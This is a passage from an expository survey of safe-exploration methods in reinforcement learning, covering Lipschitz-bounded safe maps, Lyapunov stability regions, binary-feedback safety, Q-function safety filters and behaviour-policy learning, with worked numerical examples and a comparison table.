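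Measurements are noisy, so the rover has to use a cautious lower estimate of $g$ instead of a single reading. Earlier methods obtained this estimate from a Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a local average. The map is a grid, and the estimate for each cell is a weighted average of all measurements within a fixed radius. The computer keeps running totals for every cell, and a new measurement changes only the totals nearby, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

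The simpler estimate blurs the map because it averages over neighbouring cells. Its error margin is $L\lambda$, where λ is the averaging radius, plus a noise term that shrinks with more data. With the settings from the paper's first test, the margin is ±0.119 with 25 measurements near a cell and ±0.100 with 100. More data can't bring it below ±0.08, the value of $L\lambda$ in that test.

Murali and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the rover never enters an unsafe state. They also prove that the final policy is close to the best safe one, but this guarantee is loose. With their discount factor of 0.99, it allows a shortfall of more than 16 in total reward, which cannot exceed 100 if each step earns at most 1.

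In a test on a 40-by-40 grid of real terrain data from Mars, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe, the Lipschitz-based method took 0.79 seconds of computing time and caused no violations. A Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and caused one violation. The gain in speed is convincing and matters for a rover with a small computer, but the Lipschitz-based method needs more measurements to extend its map.

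The reported size of the safe set is harder to accept. The paper lists 1,979 safe states for the new method and 674 for the older one, but a 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and a sixth of them were unsafe. The older method also ran with a rule that stops expansion once the best route no longer leads outwards, so it did not try to certify as many states as possible. Murali and colleagues reused $L = 0.08$ from their randomly generated maps and do not report checking it against the Martian slopes.

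A growing map of safe states lets the system move far from its original behaviour as evidence accumulates, which a fixed safety zone does not. ActSafe similarly grows a set of safe policies. But a map of safe states protects only against dangers that come from being in a particular state. Bidding has hardly any of these, so there is little for $g$ to represent.

### When nobody knows where an action leads

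A robot on unfamiliar ground may not know how far a given motor command will carry it. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, apply the Lipschitz condition to the robot's movements. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that two constants are known. The constant $L_s$ limits how much the next state changes with the current one, and $L_a$ limits how much it changes with the action. If action $a'$ in state $s'$ once led to $s''$, then action $a$ in state $s$ must lead to a state within

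$$L_s\,d(s',s)+L_a\,d(a',a)$$

of $s''$. Every further observation gives another such limit, and the true result must satisfy all of them.

A state counts as safe if the robot is certain to be able to return from it to the starting set. In one of their simulations, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm up to 3 units from the centre, then increasingly muddy, and at 9 units the robot is stuck for good. $L_s$ is 3 and $L_a$ is 1. Suppose the robot jumps 3 units back from position 3 and lands at 0. Position 4 is 1 unit from position 3, so with $L_s = 3$ the same jump from there must land within 3 units of 0, on firm ground. The robot can therefore classify every position between 3 and 4 as safe before visiting any of them. The jump from 4 would actually land at 1.5, because the mud shortens it.

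This guarantee is certain rather than probable, as long as the constants are large enough. Overestimating them only slows the expansion, but underestimating them removes the guarantee, just as underestimating $L_Q$ does.

Bıyık and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the next experiment. Random jumps got the robot stuck in the mud after a few actions. Always choosing the action expected to add the most to the safe set worked well at first, but later failed in a second simulation with hills. The robot stayed near one end of the line, looking for small gains, while the safe set on the other side stopped growing at 1.7 of a possible 6.6 units. Choosing the action that removed the most uncertainty about all movements gave a larger safe set in the end.

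The method needs much more computation when a state consists of several numbers, and both tests had only one dimension. The mud simulation used 101 positions. At the same resolution, three dimensions would require about a million, and the algorithm considers every action at each one. The method also assumes that an action always has the same result, which would not hold under a random disturbance such as a gust of wind.

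*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* describes how far this kind of expansion can go. Its "feasible zone", which differs from the safety zone in this article, is a set of state-action pairs from which the system can continue without ever breaking a constraint. Because the model is uncertain, it gives several possible next states for each pair. A pair belongs to the feasible zone only if each of those states is allowed and has at least one action with which it forms a pair in the zone.

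Suppose a vehicle on a track must not pass position 5, and it can always hold its position by braking. In the model, before any tests, "forward" can move it by 1, 2 or 3. The vehicle is allowed to go forward from 2, because it will end up at 3, 4 or 5, but not from 3, because it might end up at 6.

The vehicle then tries "forward" at 2 and lands at 3. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, going forward from 3 must lead to a position within 1 of that result, so between 2 and 4. Under the original model, the only possible results are 4, 5 and 6, so the result must be 4. Similar reasoning shows that going forward from 4 leads to 5, which is allowed, and that going forward from 5 leads to 6, which is not. The vehicle may now go forward from 3 and 4 as well, and no further data could enlarge the zone. The paper calls this end point an equilibrium.

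One test was enough here, but the method usually has to alternate between running tests and enlarging the zone. Removing every result inconsistent with the data is NP-hard, and no fast exact method is known. The practical algorithm removes only those it can identify quickly, so the zone is somewhat smaller but still safe. In experiments on standard control tasks, the algorithm expanded the zone without violating any constraint. The theory also assumes that each run can start in any chosen state, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than on a road.

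With this approach, an operator can tell when more exploration would be pointless. A safety zone doesn't provide that stopping point, but it also works when outcomes are random and nobody can list them.

### Keeping a machine able to recover

Many machines have a state they should return to, such as an upright position or a steady speed in the middle of a lane. The most useful definition of safety for these machines is that the controller can always bring them back to that state. The states from which it can do so form the *region of attraction*. This region is small for a pendulum balanced upright by a weak motor, because the motor cannot lift the pendulum again once it leans too far.

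Engineers can find such a region with a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number to every state. The number is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a point in a bowl. If the controller reduces the number at every step that starts below some value $c$, the number stays below $c$ and the machine must eventually reach the target. The engineer only has to check single steps instead of simulating the whole future.

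Suppose the state is the distance $x$ from the target, and the Lyapunov function is $v(x) = x^2$. At $x = 2$, $v$ is 4. If the model predicts that the next state will lie between 1.4 and 1.9, $v$ will be at most 3.61, so the state passes the test. If the prediction were 1.4 to 2.1, $v$ could rise to 4.41, and the state would fail until more data narrowed the range.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, built a learning method on this test. It starts with a rough model of the machine and a controller that works near the target. The system then considers only actions that are certain to leave it inside the current region, and takes those whose results are most uncertain. The new data improve the model, which allows a better controller and usually a larger region.

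A computer can test only a finite grid of states, so Lipschitz constants are used to extend the test to the states between grid points. At each grid point, $v$ must fall by more than a margin proportional to the grid spacing. Very near the target, $v$ is smaller than this margin, so no state there can pass the test, and safety depends on the original controller.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated region lies entirely inside the true one. They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the region was much larger, the controller performed better, and the pendulum had never fallen. However, they used narrower error margins than the proof requires. The narrower margins hold with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states at once.

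The practical version also keeps exploratory actions within a fixed distance of the current controller's action, which creates an action zone inside a certified region. Berkenkamp and colleagues use this zone to save data, because distant actions are unlikely to enlarge the region, and rely on the Lyapunov test for safety. An operator who also cares about performance could set the zone's width from $L_Q$, and so limit both the danger and the lost value.

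The method's main difficulty is finding a suitable Lyapunov function. Energy is a good candidate for many mechanical systems, as is a learned estimate of future cost. An advertising budget has no resting point to return to, so it has no equivalent of a region of attraction.

### When the only signal is safe or unsafe

Sometimes the operator gets no measurement of the safety margin. A human supervisor may only mark each action as acceptable or not. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) presents LoBiSaRL, a method for this case. It is designed to make every action in an episode safe with high probability, even if the system moves partly at random.

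Checking only the next action would not achieve this. A car travelling at 100 km/h, 1 metre from a wall, may have done nothing unsafe so far but has no safe action left. LoBiSaRL avoids such situations by limiting how far the system departs from a *conservative policy*, which changes the state only slightly at each step. For a car, such a policy could be to drive slowly at a constant speed.

The method gives every combination of state and action a hidden safety score, and a fixed formula converts this score into the probability that the action is safe. With the usual logistic formula, a score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and 7 gives 99.9%. The score depends on known features of the situation, such as speed and distance, with weights that the system learns from the yes-or-no signals. Wachi and colleagues assume that the features are Lipschitz continuous, so the score cannot change suddenly.

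Let $x_t$ be the distance between the chosen action and the conservative one at step $t$, let $\ell$ be a cautious estimate of the current score, and let $z$ be the lowest score allowed. An episode ends at step $T$. The requirement is

$$\ell-L_1\Big\{L_2(T-t)+(L_3-1)\,x_t+L_3\sum_{u=t+1}^{T-1}x_u+x_T\Big\}\ge z.$$

$L_1$ bounds how fast the score changes with the state and the action. The $L_2$ term accounts for the drift that occurs even under the conservative policy. $L_3$ measures the effect of departing from that policy, both directly and through the states the departure leads to.

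To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose 50 steps remain, the current score is at least 8, and the lowest allowed score is 7. At a score of 7, all 51 actions are safe with a probability of about 95%. Let $L_1 = 1$, $L_2 = 0.01$ and $L_3 = 3$. Drift may use up 0.5 of the margin of 1, which leaves 0.5 for departures from the conservative policy. The system can depart by 0.25 now and follow that policy afterwards, or depart by about 0.0033 at every step.

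The published bound is stricter than necessary because it adds up the possible changes from each step to the next, which counts later departures more than once. Comparing the first step directly with the last replaces $L_3$ in the sum with $L_3 - 2$. In the example, the system could then depart by about 0.0096 at every step, nearly three times as far as the published bound allows.

LoBiSaRL computes the cautious estimate $\ell$ from a Lipschitz argument and from learned weights, and uses whichever is higher. Early in training, there are few signals, so the Lipschitz argument gives the better estimate, but later the learned weights usually do.

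Wachi and colleagues tested the method on 100 randomly generated grids, where 20% of moves did not go in the intended direction. The reward in the table is relative to that of an agent that ignored safety.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Checks only the next action | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead removed the remaining unsafe actions but reduced the reward by another 0.10. The grids were generated to match the method's assumption about the safety score, so the test does not show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

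LoBiSaRL and the safety zone both multiply a distance from a trusted policy by a Lipschitz constant, but LoBiSaRL limits the probability of an unsafe action, while the safety zone limits lost reward. A car that always drove very slowly would therefore satisfy LoBiSaRL's limit however much reward it lost, and the safety zone would permit an unsafe action that seldom occurred. An operator who needs both kinds of protection can use the smaller of the two allowed distances at each step.

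The method of Wachi and colleagues also has to track the state over time, because each departure may push the system closer to danger. The safety zone calculation doesn't have to, because the Q function of the safe policy already accounts for everything that happens after an action. This is a considerable advantage when only reward matters.

### Correcting an action before it takes effect

If an operator already has a policy that performs well but sometimes proposes dangerous actions, a *safety filter* can check each proposed action and replace it if necessary. The policy can then learn or explore in any way, as long as every action goes through the filter before it is carried out.

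The safety layer that Dalal and colleagues introduced in 2018 is an early example. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, it makes the smallest correction that satisfies a constraint on the system's immediate state. The calculation is simple if the constrained quantity changes linearly with the action. Let it be $c + w\cdot a$, with an upper limit $C$. If an action $a$ would exceed the limit, the nearest permitted action is

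$$a-\frac{c+w\cdot a-C}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

Suppose two heaters with settings $a_1$ and $a_2$ produce a temperature of $60 + 2a_1 + a_2$ degrees, and the limit is 80. The policy outputs settings of 8 and 9, which would give 85 degrees. The excess is 5 and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 5, so the layer subtracts 2 from the first setting and 1 from the second. The new settings are 6 and 8, which give 80 degrees.

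The correction depends on accurate values for $c$ and $w$, and it accounts for only the next step. If a car is 1 metre from a wall, there may be no correction that helps, so the filter needs to intervene earlier, while the car can still stop.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses a second Q function to decide when to intervene. The method divides states into safe, unsafe and irrecoverable. In an irrecoverable state, the accident has not happened yet, but no action can prevent it. It trains the second Q function on a separate reward, which is a positive number up to 1 for each step outside the unsafe area and a large penalty for entering it.

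The penalty grows with time to cancel out discounting. With γ = 0.99, entering the unsafe area after 100 steps brings a penalty of 273, which is discounted to 100 at the start of the episode. The positive rewards of an episode always add up to less than 100, so the penalty for an unavoidable accident outweighs them however late the accident comes. The highest Q value in a state is therefore positive if the system can stay safe from there and negative if it can't. The filter accepts the policy's action if that action's safety Q value is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value.

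With the true Q function, a threshold of 0 would keep the system safe at all times. Errors in a learned Q function remove this guarantee, so Sue and colleagues raise the threshold until the filter works in tests. They found the threshold by trying many values in a simulated driving task in which the shortest route led through a forbidden area. The filtered policy completed every test episode safely, with an average return of 7.08. Two other methods that were also completely safe had returns of 2.84 and −2.10. An unfiltered policy had a return of 46.38 but stayed safe in only 1.7% of episodes.

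They also tested the filter on a soft robotic limb that should not bend more than 30 degrees. They trained the filter in a simulator that was typically off by about 15 degrees. The limb stayed within the limit, but only after they raised the threshold from 0 to 90, which made the filter very restrictive. This is encouraging evidence that a high threshold can compensate for a poor simulator, but it comes from one device and one fixed sequence of movements.

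Unlike a safety zone, a filter based on a safety Q function can permit an action far from anything the safe policy would do, and it can catch dangers several steps ahead. But the agent must have accidents for the safety Q function to learn from, so training needs a simulator or a place where failures do no harm. Like SEAS and TAIL-Safe, the filter also needs accurate predictions for individual actions, while a safety zone does not.

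### Learning only from safe behaviour

If training must never reach an unsafe state and no simulator is available, the system can learn entirely from behaviour that is already safe. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) start with a *behaviour policy* $\pi_b$ that they assume never leaves the safe set. This policy needn't perform well, but it must vary its actions enough for the system to learn which are better. An engineer can build it by adding randomness to a reliable controller, or by fitting a policy to records that contain no unsafe states.

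The learned policy has the same form as the tilted rule for choosing bids:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat{Q}(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

Lim and colleagues' formula uses the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ where Mou and colleagues' rule uses a bell curve around the safe bid. Mou and colleagues use their rule to collect new data, whereas Lim and colleagues collect data with $\pi_b$ alone and use their formula for training and for the final policy.

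During training, the formula replaces the maximum in the usual Q-learning target with

$$\lambda\ln\sum_{a}\pi_b(a\mid s')\,e^{\hat{Q}(s',a)/\lambda}.$$

This reduces the influence of overestimated actions. Suppose the behaviour policy takes one action 99% of the time, with an estimated value of 10, and another 1% of the time, with an estimate of 14. Ordinary Q-learning would use 14 in its target. With λ = 1, the new expression gives about 10.4.

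The protection is weaker when the system acts. In the same example, the learned policy would choose the rare action 36% of the time. If that action is harmless only when the system takes it occasionally, the learned policy could leave the safe set even though the behaviour policy never did. Lim and colleagues also mix a small amount of every action into $\pi_b$ when they calculate the target, to avoid probabilities of zero. The formula for the learned policy includes this mixture, so the policy can sometimes take actions that $\pi_b$ never takes. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, their approach allows a small chance of visiting unsafe states.

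In tests on a small grid with holes, the method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning did when learning from the same behaviour. On the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it reached the best possible result in both versions with a few fixed actions, while most other methods failed or were unstable. It performed poorly in two versions with continuous actions, which Lim and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate estimate of the behaviour policy.

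The approach requires no Lipschitz constant and can make training no riskier than running a controller the operator already trusts. However, someone else must first show that the behaviour policy is safe, which is difficult. The approach also cannot discover actions that this policy never tries, whereas a safety zone deliberately permits new actions.

### Testing whole policies

Sometimes people can judge only a complete performance, for example when they watch two recordings of a walking robot and say which gait they prefer. The robot has to carry out both gaits before anyone can compare them, so every policy they compare must already meet the safety requirement.

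In this situation, the operator can limit how far the policy's parameters change instead of limiting its actions. The parameters θ are the numbers that define the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. Let $C(\theta)$ be the expected cost of running the policy, such as the number of falls per 100 runs, and let $d$ be the highest expected cost allowed. If $C$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$, any policy whose parameters are within $(d - C(\theta))/L$ of the current ones is safe. With a current cost of 6, a limit of 10 and $L = 20$, the permitted distance is 0.2.

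A second constant can allow larger steps. The *smoothness constant* $M$ limits how fast the slope of the cost changes, whereas $L$ limits the slope itself. For a change Δ in the parameters, this gives

$$C(\theta+\Delta)\le C(\theta)+\nabla C(\theta)\cdot\Delta+\tfrac{M}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

Here $\nabla C$ is the slope at the current policy. If the slope in the desired direction is 2 and $M$ is 10, the cost stays below 10 for steps of up to 0.72, more than three times the distance that $L$ alone permits.

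The operator has no formula for the slope, so they estimate it from two trials, one with the parameters moved 0.1 in the chosen direction and one with them moved 0.1 in the opposite direction. Methods that use only such trial results are called *zeroth-order* methods. Both trial policies are within 0.2 of the current one, so they are safe. If the trials measured the cost exactly, the estimated slope would be wrong by at most $M \times 0.1 / 2 = 0.5$. Allowing for this error reduces the largest safe step from 0.72 to 0.68. Random variation between runs requires a further margin.

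The evaluators' choices show which direction improves the policy. Under the usual logistic model of preferences, if 73% of them prefer the first trial policy to the second, the first is better by 1 unit. The parameters of the two policies differ by 0.2, so quality improves by about 5 units per unit of change in that direction. The operator can then take the largest step in that direction within the cost limit.

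Murali and colleagues point to recent methods for policies with adjustable parameters that also keep every policy within its constraints throughout learning. They say these methods suit large or continuous problems, where a map of individual states would be impractical.

These trials test coordinated behaviour, unlike random actions drawn separately from a fixed safety zone. The starting point also moves with every successful step, so the search can move far from the original policy.

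The constants are harder to justify, however. A small change to one weight of a neural network can alter the action in every state, so $L$ and $M$ may be very large. Estimating the slope for each of 1,000 parameters separately also takes 2,000 trial policies, and people would have to watch them all. The approach therefore works best for policies with few parameters. The limit on $C$, like the limit on lost value, applies only to an average.

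### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the operator needs | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety zone around each action | An acceptable policy and $L_Q$ | Expected loss of value stays within the allowance | Misses better actions outside the zone; permits rare disasters |
| Growing map of safe states | A safe starting set, known results of actions, and a Lipschitz constant for the safety margin | With high probability, the system enters no unsafe state | Many measurements; a grid of all states |
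| Lipschitz limits on movement | A safe starting set, the constants $L_s$ and $L_a$, and no randomness | The system can always return to the starting set | Computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions |
| Feasible zone and uncertain model | A model that includes every possible result, continuity, and no randomness | No constraint violations | Finding the most precise model is NP-hard |
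| Lyapunov function | A controller that works near the target, a suitable function, and a model with error margins | With high probability, the system can return to the target | A grid of all states; needs a state to return to |
| LoBiSaRL | A conservative policy, safety features and several Lipschitz constants | With high probability, every action in the episode is safe | Lower reward, with no limit on the loss |
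| Safety layer | The effect of each action on the constrained quantity | The next state is within the limit, if the model is right and a correction exists | Can act too late |
| Safety filter with a Q function | A simulator or another place where failures are harmless | The system stays recoverable, if the Q function is exact | Accidents during training; a restrictive threshold |
| Safe-Support Q-Learning | A varied behaviour policy that stays safe | Training is as safe as the behaviour policy | No guarantee for the learned policy; no new kinds of action |
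| Limited steps in policy parameters | A safe policy, and $L$ and $M$ for its expected cost | Every policy tested meets the limit on expected cost | Many trials; constants that are hard to establish |
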